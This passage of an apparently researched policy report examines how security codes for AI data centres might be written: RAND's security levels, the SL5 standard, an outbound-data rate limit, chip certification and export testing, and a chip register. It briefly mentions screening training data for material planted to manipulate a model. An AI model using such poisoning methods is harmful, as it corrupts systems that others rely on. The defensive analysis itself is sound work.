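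All the AI-specific documents are voluntary. Guo and Tomlinson's draft is voluntary for anyone outside government, and neither ETSI's specification nor the SL5 standard described below cites a law or contract that obliges an operator to comply. The closest thing to an obligation is a developer's own safety policy. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what such a policy might contain. In it, a hypothetical developer promises to meet at least the third of RAND's five security levels. METR based the example mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily.

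IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a policy institute, explains why voluntary rules may fall short. A company that loses its model does not bear the full cost to national security or to other firms, so it is likely to spend too little on protection. IAPS suggests that governments write a standard into their purchasing and export rules. In a separate report, RAND describes four possible arrangements:

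- a standard that the government enforces on high-risk developers
- government approval of developers that want federal customers
- an industry consortium that certifies its members
- self-regulation with government help

Only the first would resemble boiler law.

### How capable an attacker to plan for

The designer of a secure site has to choose what kind of attacker the site must withstand, much as a boiler designer chooses a working pressure. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the usual scale. It identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer and groups attackers by their people, time and money, with one security level (SL) for each group.

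| Level | Attackers the site should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
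| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

The attackers' assumed budget rises tenfold between SL3 and SL4 but a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5. Confidence in the defence also drops, from "likely" stopping the attackers at the lower levels to only "plausibly" stopping them at SL5.

"The site shall meet SL3" would be a bad clause because, as Herley's argument about security claims implies, no test can establish that a site would defeat ten experts with a million dollars. A level is more useful as a heading for measures that the committee believes would stop such attackers and that an inspector can check. RAND proposed preliminary benchmarks of this sort for each level, and Jair Aguirre of RAND presented an SL3 standard at a NIST workshop in July 2026.

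The programme for that workshop (NIST, 2026) also included a standard framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the SL5 standard, and an AI version of the rules for secret government facilities. If all of these drafts came into use separately, data-centre builders could need several different approvals, like the boiler makers who needed twenty-two stamps.

A single level for every site would be either too weak for the most valuable models or too burdensome for everyone else. The committee must also decide where to begin. IAPS recommends starting with current best practice and adding stricter levels later, but it also notes that some protections are cheaper to build in at the start than to add afterwards. The SL5 Task Force chose for this reason to begin with the work that takes longest. A code could combine the two approaches by requiring an SL3-type minimum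 at every site it covers and applying a few SL5 construction rules to new buildings that may later hold more dangerous models.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed draft for the top level. Version 0.1 appeared in March from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The task force wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft's main example is a company whose models do most of its AI research internally, so the design is not primarily for a public chatbot.

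The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. Each entry reproduces a NIST control, fills in some of its blanks and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control requires an organisation to identify and authenticate devices before they connect, but lets the organisation specify which devices. Thiergart and colleagues specify the AI accelerators that handle protected models. They cover only requirements with long lead times, and they leave many other blanks to the organisation, including how often to test whether data can escape. Organisations that use the draft voluntarily can fill these in themselves, but a regulator would need to fill them in for a mandatory code.

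The requirements fall into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain.

In the network stream's design, the SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the protected weights and the computers that need direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by AI models run elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments. Each enclave must fit within one facility and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. Traffic between sites on the wider SL5 network must pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

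The physical stream borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US government's rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier. Wireless equipment is banned, and so are windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following them in. Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or fifteen if it is in approved containers. Racks that process protected models need shielding that reduces signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

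In the machine stream, accelerators have to keep data secret even from the server that contains them. Current products do not meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on the server's main processor, and that commercial designs do not claim to resist physical attack. Designers have to build in the missing protections before a chip goes into production, so a rule issued today would affect only chips that reach data centres some years from now.

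The personnel stream sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. The employer repeats its background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The supply-chain stream covers purchased hardware and data. Outside data must stay in a separate area until software has screened it for material planted to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review whatever the software flags.

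The task force doubts that a private company can vet employees well enough without government help. It does not know whether anyone can build a reliable detector of malicious training data, and it considers the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It is also unsure whether any encryption arrangement can protect a long-distance link from a leading state. According to an appendix, suitable accelerators may not arrive in time, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring of staff. The draft also lets a company's own security chief approve the building, and the task force asks whether that gives much assurance.

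Given these doubts, the parts ready to become law are those an inspector can already check, namely the doors, the walls and the two encryption devices. A compulsory clause on malicious data would be premature, because operators would either break it or hold a certificate for a defence that doesn't work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a narrower design for sites that only run finished models, using devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND considers the design buildable with proven technology, but its fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for most commercial work.

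### Prescribing the means or the result

A prescriptive clause tells the builder what to install, such as two encryption devices from different makers. A performance clause sets a required result and leaves the method open, as the 100-decibel figure does for the shielding. Inspectors find prescriptive clauses easier to apply, and small firms can comply with them without doing much engineering of their own. But a prescriptive clause can stay in force after the reason for it no longer holds. Two encryption devices sold by different companies might contain the same flawed software, and the site would still comply without having the protection the clause was meant to provide.

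Performance clauses give engineers room to improve, but they only work if somebody can measure the result. A technician can test a rack's shielding by putting a transmitter inside and a receiver outside, then comparing the signals with the door open and closed. No similar test exists for SP 800-53's instruction to "prevent the exfiltration of information", meaning its removal without permission. If that instruction became law, each inspector would have to decide what was enough. The boiler code deals with this by prescribing most details and requiring tests of the result where good ones exist. An AI code would probably do the same, with a smaller share of tests.

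### A clause that an inspector could test

Part of the instruction about exfiltration can become a measurable limit on how fast data leaves. Model weights are very large, while answers and research summaries are small, so a connection slow enough to make stealing the weights take a long time can still carry the useful output. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that the limit holds even when nobody notices an attempted theft. Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate limits as an option for high-security sites, but neither draft gives a figure.

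One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second it takes 8 million seconds to leave.

| Limit on outbound data | 1 terabyte of weights | 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |

The half-terabyte column matters because a thief could take a compressed copy of the model instead of the original file. A model with a trillion weights occupies 1 terabyte at eight bits per weight. An intruder who controls a computer in the enclave could round the weights to four bits each, which would halve the file size and the transfer time but lose some quality.

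A clause might read: *The total data leaving a weight enclave across all connections in any one second shall not exceed 8S/T bits, where S is the size in bytes of the smallest usable copy of the weights and T is the shortest permitted time, in seconds, for a complete copy to leave.* For a one-terabyte copy and a minimum of one year, the limit would be about 0.25 megabits per second. The regulator would also have to specify how S is calculated, for instance at four bits per weight, or operators would choose a larger S to get a higher limit.

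An inspector would first compare the cabling plan with the actual cables. This check covers every line out of the enclave, including those used to manage servers and control cooling. The inspector would then connect a traffic generator inside and a counter outside, try to send data at thousands of times the limit, and record how much arrived. The test has to run on all lines at once, because ten lines that each meet a limit of 1 megabit per second would together let a terabyte out in about nine days. Next, somebody with full administrator privileges would try to raise the limit from a keyboard, and should fail. Finally, the inspector would seal the device and note its running total, to compare with the operator's records at the next visit.

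The words "in any one second" are meant to prevent bursts. If the clause limited only the monthly average to 1 megabit per second, an operator could send a third of a terabyte in a few minutes and then send nothing for the rest of the month.

The limit of one megabit per second allows roughly 20,000 words of plain English each second, enough for about 2,000 people to receive ten words a second each. That may suit an internal research team, but it would be too little for a public service with millions of users. The limit also obstructs training across several sites. If two enclaves had to exchange a terabyte of updates every day, the link would need about 93 megabits per second, and a thief could use the same capacity to copy out the whole model in a day. Thiergart and colleagues would send such transfers on encrypted drives, and they recognise that this might make distributed training impractical.

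The clause would also not stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive, so it relies on the rules for physical access and personnel. It would do little against a patient thief, who could take a terabyte in about two and a half years by using a tenth of a 1-megabit-per-second limit. That is within the time that RAND allows an SL5 attacker, and IAPS reports that Chinese state hackers have remained undetected in critical US networks for months or years. The limit gives defenders time to notice a theft, so it has little value without monitoring. It also does not cover copies outside the enclave, and according to the FAR.AI talk *Security*, some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

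Some valuable information is also too small for the limit to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a training technique. A rival may also learn from the permitted output. In a distillation attack, somebody collects a model's answers to many questions, all sent legitimately through the connection, and trains a cheaper model to imitate them.

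### Who votes and who interprets

Most of the people who know AI data centres best work for the companies that a code would regulate. The SL5 Task Force consulted developers, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, as well as officials and independent researchers. The acknowledgements in its draft list the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and several former Google security executives, though the task force says that being listed does not imply agreement with the whole text. The draft would probably be worse without help from industry, but each clause could favour one supplier over another. For example, a rule on how accelerators isolate memory would determine whose chips a developer could buy.

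The boiler code has produced a case of this kind. McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee for heating boilers. He and the subcommittee's chairman, an executive of the Hartford insurance company, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, whose reply went out on ASME's letterhead and suggested that a delay would be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

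Hydrolevel sued under the antitrust laws. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority, even though it had neither approved their plan nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to supervise the people who speak for them. ASME tightened its procedures. It now has several people review an interpretation, publishes it, and requires committee members to disclose conflicts of interest.

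The harm came from a private letter interpreting the code, whose text had not changed, so rules about committee votes would not have prevented it. But interested companies can also sway the votes. In 1980 steel producers recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic electrical conduit, which was defeated by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim against this conduct in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). The usual safeguard, found in the American National Standards Institute's rules, is that no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. For an AI code, chip makers, developers and data-centre operators would have to count as one interest whenever the same company is all three. Otherwise, a large firm could fill seats in each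 category.

### Who may read the code

Private bodies such as ASME fund much of their work by selling their standards, and a complete boiler code costs many thousands of dollars. Once a state adopts the text, people have to pay to read the law they must obey. Carl Malamud's organisation Public.Resource.Org posted hundreds of such standards online for free, and three standards bodies sued it in 2013. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that non-commercial posting of standards that governments had incorporated into law was fair use, which copyright law allows. The court left open whether the standards lose their copyright. In 2024 the European Union's Court of Justice ordered the European Commission to release toy-safety standards that form part of EU law.

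Standards bodies object that free copies could destroy the income that pays for revising the standards. The American court found little evidence of this, and many of these bodies now offer free online copies that readers cannot print or download. A drafter can avoid most of the dispute by starting from NIST's publications, which have no copyright in the United States. ETSI lets anyone download its documents for free but restricts copying. ISO sells its standards.

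Secrecy is a less familiar problem, because an AI security code may depend on documents that governments wrote for secret facilities. The SL5 draft's reference list links to copies of two National Security Agency specifications on unofficial archive sites, including the one behind the 100-decibel figure. A court could hardly fine an operator for breaching a rule whose official text the operator had no right to see. The regulator would have to get permission to publish the relevant pages or write its own figures into the code. It could still keep a particular site's floor plans and alarm settings confidential.

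### Keeping up with the technology

ASME publishes a new edition of its code every two years, and some states, such as Alaska, take several more years to adopt it. A critic could reasonably object that a similar delay would make an AI code worthless, because chips, models and methods of attack would have changed by then.

The objection is strong for rules about software. A clause that named approved security products or known attacks would be out of date before most legislatures could vote on it. The objection is weaker for rules about the building and the basic layout of the network, which operators cannot change quickly. A wall without gaps will be as useful against a spy in ten years as it is now. The long lead times for buildings and chips are also a reason to settle these rules early.

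Performance clauses also help, because a limit such as 8S/T adjusts when models change, without anyone amending the code. If the protected weights grow tenfold, the permitted rate rises tenfold, and if developers learn to fit the same dangerous abilities into a smaller file, the rate falls. But the formula assumes that a thief has to move a large file. If copying a model's abilities through its answers became easier than that, the limit would protect much less, even in data centres that met it.

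Changes of that sort need a faster procedure. Between editions, ASME issues "code cases", which allow a new material or method before the committee has added it to the main text. An AI regulator could do the same for new designs and issue emergency requirements when researchers find a serious flaw. But quick rulings by a few experts are the easiest part of a code to misuse, as the Hydrolevel affair shows. A regulator should therefore publish each ruling with its reasons and the names and employers of the people who wrote it. An expiry date, perhaps after a year, would force the full committee to adopt the ruling or let it lapse, and would slow the build-up of security rules that Herley predicts.

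## Certifying chips and components before they are installed

An inspector can check a wall or a cable on site but has to take the chips largely on trust, because examining every layer of a chip destroys it. Boiler inspectors have a similar problem with steel, so they rely on the material test report that comes with each plate. AI chips already have records that partly serve the same purpose, but no law combines them into one certificate.

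### A test report for a chip

| Entry in a steel report | Equivalent for an AI chip | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Heat number, which identifies the furnace load | Serial number and a secret key inside the chip | Better than steel, because a key is much harder to copy than a stamp |
| Chemical composition | Design version and firmware version | Poorly: a buyer can check the firmware to some extent, but hardly the design |
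| Name of the mill | Foundry, memory supplier, packaging plant and board assembler | Fairly well, but several companies have to sign |
| Strength test | Performance and reliability tests | Well for speed, less well for reliability |

During production, the manufacturer puts a different secret key into each chip and signs a digital certificate for it. The buyer's computer later sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the computer checks the signature against the certificate. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can do this. They can also provide an attestation, a signed report of the firmware they are running, which the buyer compares with the manufacturer's published values. But the chip produces this report itself, so someone who has altered its circuits may be able to make it report the approved firmware while it runs something else.

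A buyer also needs to know the parts' provenance, meaning who handled them on the way. For a whole server, the assembler can sign a list of the components at the factory, and the buyer can compare the list with the machine on delivery. This should reveal a card swapped in transit, but not one that was already bad when the assembler fitted it.

Software needs its own checks. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that ready-made programs for accelerators may contain compromised code. It recommends fixing the exact version of each program and checking its hash, a short value calculated from the file. A matching hash shows that the buyer has the file the supplier released, but it does not reveal whether an intruder altered the file before its release.

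### Why a sample of chips proves less than a sample of steel

A heat of steel is one load of molten metal, mixed in the furnace, so a mill can learn a good deal about the whole heat by pulling one piece apart. It could not test all its steel this way, because the test destroys the piece.

Chip makers are better at catching accidental defects. They test every chip electrically, first on the wafer (the disc of silicon on which the foundry makes many chips at once) and again after packaging. But engineers derive these tests from the intended design and look for broken wires and slow transistors. A chip with an extra circuit that stays idle until it receives a particular sequence of inputs would probably pass.

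A saboteur may not need to add a circuit to a chip. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker and colleagues sabotaged a random-number generator based on Intel's design by changing only the impurities that control how parts of the silicon conduct. The generator still passed its built-in test and a standard set of statistical tests, but an attacker who knew about the change could have guessed its output.

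Inspectors can look for such changes by removing a chip's layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Endres Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, compared images of four chips with their design files and found 37 of the 40 differences planted for the experiment. All three misses were in the newest chip, whose 28-nanometre technology is several generations behind that of Nvidia's H200 accelerator. The method also requires the design files, which manufacturers guard closely.

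The chance of finding an alteration therefore depends on where it is made. If someone changes the design files or the masks that print the circuits, every chip carries the change, and a laboratory that took a few apart would have some chance of finding it. If someone alters a handful of chips on their way to one customer, the laboratory would have to pick one of those chips to find the change, and the customer could not use the chips that were taken apart.

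### The laboratory test for chips going to China

The closest thing to compulsory certification of AI chips is an American export rule. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed officials to consider exports of certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a third-party laboratory must confirm what the exporter said about the chips in its licence application.

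The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second for the H200, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. AMD advertises about 2,615 trillion for the MI325X, which gives 20,920, less than half a per cent below the limit.

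The laboratory has to be able to confirm four figures:

- total processing performance
- memory bandwidth
- the bandwidth of the chip's connections to other devices
- the amount of memory packaged with the chip

Each of the four figures must be at or below the one in the application. The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, which is not one of the four, and explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch.

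The rule doesn't specify a test method, which is a gap because TPP is a theoretical maximum that chips always fall short of when running actual programs. A laboratory that measured a TPP of 15,000 would still have to find out whether the circuits or removable software limited the chip's performance. For example, Nvidia launched a graphics card in February 2021 with a limit on its speed at mining cryptocurrency, and the next month accidentally published a driver that lifted the limit.

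The rule also does not require a security test of the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that laboratories would verify "performance and security", but all four figures concern performance, so a chip with a hidden circuit could meet all of them.

According to the Bureau's explanation of the rule, the laboratory may test a representative sample of a batch instead of every chip. The Bureau set no sample size or confidence level, so the laboratory chooses the sample. One laboratory could test five chips and another five thousand from identical shipments, and both would comply.

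To count as independent, a laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee. The rule does not require accreditation, so nobody has to examine the laboratory's methods before it starts work. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the laboratory's clients then lose the case-by-case treatment until they find another.

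Exporters have almost certainly used the procedure, although the evidence is indirect. Nvidia (2026) told investors that its licences require an inspection in the United States before shipment, and that by late July it had shipped a fraction of the H200s it was allowed to sell. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, described exports so far as "minimal" in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), published in August, describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, of about 10,000 chips each.

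Licensed sales then rose sharply to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That would buy about 89,000 H200s at around $27,000 a chip, the price in Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*. On 17 November, a day after Washington moved to tighten other chip exports, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China.

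That is hard to reconcile with Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the same price, they would be worth about $16 billion. Perhaps the count is wrong, or Nvidia had not yet recorded the revenue, or many of the chips got there by another route without passing through an American laboratory. Nvidia's filing doesn't settle this because it includes no laboratory names or test results.

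The procedure also has a financial purpose. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must be imported before they can be tested in the United States. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, point out that this exposes them to a 25 per cent tariff that took effect on the same day as the rule. The tariff on a chip valued at $27,000 is $6,750. The government collects the same amount whether the test is superficial or thorough, which is a reason to want the methods published.

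### What 299 chips can show

If a share *p* of a large batch is faulty and the laboratory picks *n* chips at random, the chance that it picks at least one faulty chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1 per cent of the chips are faulty, the laboratory needs to pick at least 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of including a faulty one.

| Share of the batch affected | Chance that 299 chips include one | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
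|---|---|---|
| Every chip | 100 per cent | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 95 per cent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 per cent | 29,956 |

These figures assume a batch much larger than the sample. The first Chinese deliveries were of about 10,000 chips each. If one chip in a delivery of that size were altered, a sample of 299 would include it about 3 per cent of the time, and the laboratory would have to test 9,500 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

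Once a faulty chip is in the sample, the laboratory's test must also detect the fault. If the test caught a fault only half the time, the 95 per cent in the second row would fall to 78 per cent. If it could not detect a hidden circuit, even testing the whole batch would not reveal one.

Testing a small sample may be enough for the January rule. A chip's design determines its speed and memory, and an exporter trying to cheat would gain little by upgrading one chip in 10,000. A small sample could miss sabotage, though, because a spy may need only one altered chip in the right server. A regulator worried about sabotage would do better to check the identity and firmware of every chip, which is cheap and does not damage the chip, and to examine only a few under a microscope.

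### Security modules, certified version by version

Governments already certify some chips for security. FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data and protect the encryption keys. A manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to a joint office of the two governments. Officials review the report and issue the certificate.

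In one part of the certification, the module must produce the right outputs from a set of inputs for each encryption method, and anyone with the same inputs can repeat the test. The standard also has four levels of protection. At Level 3, for example, a module with a removable cover must erase its unprotected keys when somebody opens it. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between SL5 sites.

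The main complaint about certification is the queue. In 2024 and 2025, manufacturers commonly waited more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory had finished testing, which itself took months. Nvidia now releases a new data-centre chip about once a year, so a certificate might arrive after buyers have switched to a newer chip.

Updates make this worse because a certificate covers only the exact hardware and firmware versions it names. A module with new firmware is not certified until the office accepts the change. Small changes need only a short review by the laboratory, and fixes for published vulnerabilities have a quicker route, but a large change requires a new application. Until the office accepts a fix, the operator may have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version without a certificate.

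Common Criteria, an international scheme, covers a wider range of products. The developer states what its product protects and against whom, and a laboratory tests those claims. The seven assurance levels describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a high level does not guarantee that the product is strong. For the chips in bank cards and passports, laboratories study the design, attack the chip with lasers and probes, and visit the sites where staff develop and make it. The "mill" entry in the test report for AI chips could follow this precedent.

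The American branch of the scheme aims to finish an evaluation within six months, while the deepest evaluations of card chips can take a year or more. After a minor change, the developer submits an analysis of its effects and the authority can extend the certificate. A major change requires another evaluation.

Certified chips have had serious flaws that evaluators missed. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that certified Infineon chips had been generating weak encryption keys for years, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024 *EUCLEAK*, by Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab, described another flaw in Infineon chips, which had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Exploiting the flaw requires physical access to the device and expensive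 equipment, but evaluations at those levels test for such attacks.

A card chip is also tiny compared with an H200, which has 80 billion transistors, so evaluating a whole accelerator to the same depth looks unrealistic. A better target is the small part of the chip that holds the key, checks the firmware and signs the reports, since buyers rely on it to verify the rest.

### How nuclear plants buy ordinary parts

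Nuclear plants can use parts whose makers never followed nuclear rules. Many suppliers left the nuclear market after reactor orders dried up, but the plants still needed relays, pumps and circuit breakers. Under a procedure called commercial-grade dedication, the plant or a specialist company buys an ordinary part and takes responsibility for showing that it is good enough.

The buyer works out what the part has to do for safety, then lists its critical characteristics, the properties it needs to do that. For a relay, these might include its dimensions, its switching time and its ability to work during an earthquake. The buyer verifies these characteristics by testing the part, surveying the supplier's quality controls, watching the part being made, or relying on a good record of past performance, though the NRC does not normally accept a past record alone. Whoever dedicates the part must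 also report defects discovered later.

This method was harder to apply to digital parts, because no practical amount of testing covers everything that software can do. Industry guidance from 1996 therefore added the quality of the supplier's development work to the list of things to check. How the supplier controls changes also matters, because a manufacturer may revise the firmware without changing the part number. In 2022 the NRC agreed that buyers of some digital equipment could use an accredited body's safety certificate instead of surveying the supplier's development work themselves.

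An AI data-centre company could apply this method to the few parts on which its security depends. The device that limits how fast data leaves a weight enclave would suit it, since the company could test the device's critical characteristics itself, including what happens when the power fails. Accelerators would be much harder, because Nvidia has little reason to open its design records to every customer, and most customers can't take their business elsewhere.

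### Chips that pass and then fail

Even a genuine chip that has passed every test can later produce wrong results without reporting a fault. Engineers call these silent errors. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Harish Dattatraya Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced missing files to a processor core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The same core got many other calculations right.

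In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google report finding a few such cores in every several thousand machines. One core made the same encryption mistake every time. It could decrypt data it had encrypted, so a test on that core alone would have passed, but any other machine decrypting the data got gibberish.

The best count of processors that produce silent errors comes from Alibaba. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Shaobu Wang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors and found about 3.6 faulty ones in every 10,000. Tests before installation caught most of these, but about one in ten passed them all and failed a routine check in use. A sample of 299 processors from that fleet would have had only a 10 per cent chance of including a faulty one.

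These were ordinary processors, and accelerators may do better or worse. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators. It attributed six of them to silent errors, a count that includes only the errors it noticed.

A certificate issued at the factory is reliable only for a limited time, even if nobody cheats. Large operators retest their machines during maintenance and run short checks between jobs. A code could require these tests and link the results to each chip's identity, much as a boiler's tag links it to its inspection history.

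### Falsified certificates

The steel industry's system has a weakness that no test method can repair, which is that somebody has to write down the result truthfully.

| Company | What it falsified | How long it lasted | How it came out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe Steel, Japan | Strength and other data for aluminium, copper and steel products | From the 1970s at the latest until 2017 | An internal check | The chief executive resigned, a court fined the company 100 million yen, and it began to automate its test records |
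| Le Creusot Forge, France | Manufacturing records, including those of nuclear parts | The suspect files went back to 1965 | A review of the forge's records, after tests found too much carbon in a new reactor's steel | One reactor stood idle for almost two years, and the nuclear regulator ordered a review of old files and set up a channel for whistle-blowers |
| Bradken, United States | Strength and toughness tests on castings for Navy submarines | 1985 to 2017 | A colleague noticed altered test records | Bradken paid $10.9 million, and its former head of metallurgy went to prison |

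At Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, a metallurgist changed failing results to passing ones for at least 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. She was head of metallurgy for much of the time she did this, and nobody repeated her tests. Kobe Steel sent false data to more than 600 customers. Neither part failures in service nor customers' ordinary checks on delivery exposed any of the three frauds.

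Engineers later judged most of the metal safe to use, largely because the designs included safety margins. Chip security has no such margin, since an attacker can exploit a single false entry about firmware.

Digital signatures would have made the altered records at Bradken easier to spot if the testing machine had signed each reading before anyone could edit it. They would not stop someone from testing a good sample in place of a bad one. The export rule also gives exporters an obvious chance to alter the laboratory's certificate, because the laboratory gives it to the exporter, who passes it to the government. Having the laboratory file it directly would cost almost nothing.

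A second test by someone else gives stronger protection, and it is easier to do with chips than with steel. Once a steel plate is part of a vessel, checking the mill's figures means cutting out a piece, which damages the vessel. A chip survives most tests, and its identity can still be verified in the data centre. A regulator could pick serial numbers at random a year after delivery and have another laboratory repeat the measurements, as long as the owner can still hand over the chips.

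## Checking where chips are and what they compute

Factory certificates and laboratory tests before export can't show where a chip goes after delivery. A regulator who asks to retest a chip a year later may learn that the owner has sold it, moved it abroad or never installed it. Even an inspector who finds the chip in the right rack can't see what it has been computing.

Four surveys assess the methods that researchers have proposed for closing this gap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from usable now to speculative. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate how long each method would take to develop. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. One is built into the chips, two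 use devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which checks fail first as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI accelerator.)

Much of this work concerns treaties between rival states, so it assumes the operator may have a government's resources. A regulator checking domestic companies would usually face operators with fewer resources.

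| Method | What it can show | Who can check it | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who last reported holding a chip, and where | The regulator | Owners' reports, backed by spot checks |
| Signal delay | That a chip's key is within some distance of a server | Whoever runs the servers | That the key is still inside the chip |
| Attestation | Which firmware and program a chip reports running | Anyone with the maker's certificate | The maker, and the chip's defences against its owner |
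| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | The regulator | The counter and the firmware around it |
| Power and network measurements | Roughly how hard the chips worked, and whether traffic fits the declared job | Whoever controls the sensors | That nobody has bypassed or deceived the sensors |
| Re-running samples | That a declared piece of training took place | Both sides, through a shared cluster | The cluster and the test for a match |
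| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | That a chip kept to agreed rules | Everyone who has vetted the design | The guard processor and its enclosure |

### A register of chips

A chip register would work much like the National Board's files on boilers. The factory would record each chip's identity and first buyer, and later owners would report its location and any sale. Inspectors would visit some of the sites to check that the listed chips are there. New chips would be fairly easy to register because, as Scher and Thiergart note, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones.

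Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI's separate survey of large data centres covered facilities holding only 15 per cent of the chips. Even a small gap in a register could matter a great deal. A cluster of 10,000 chips is only 0.05 per cent of the total, so a register that was 99.9 per cent complete could still miss two such clusters.

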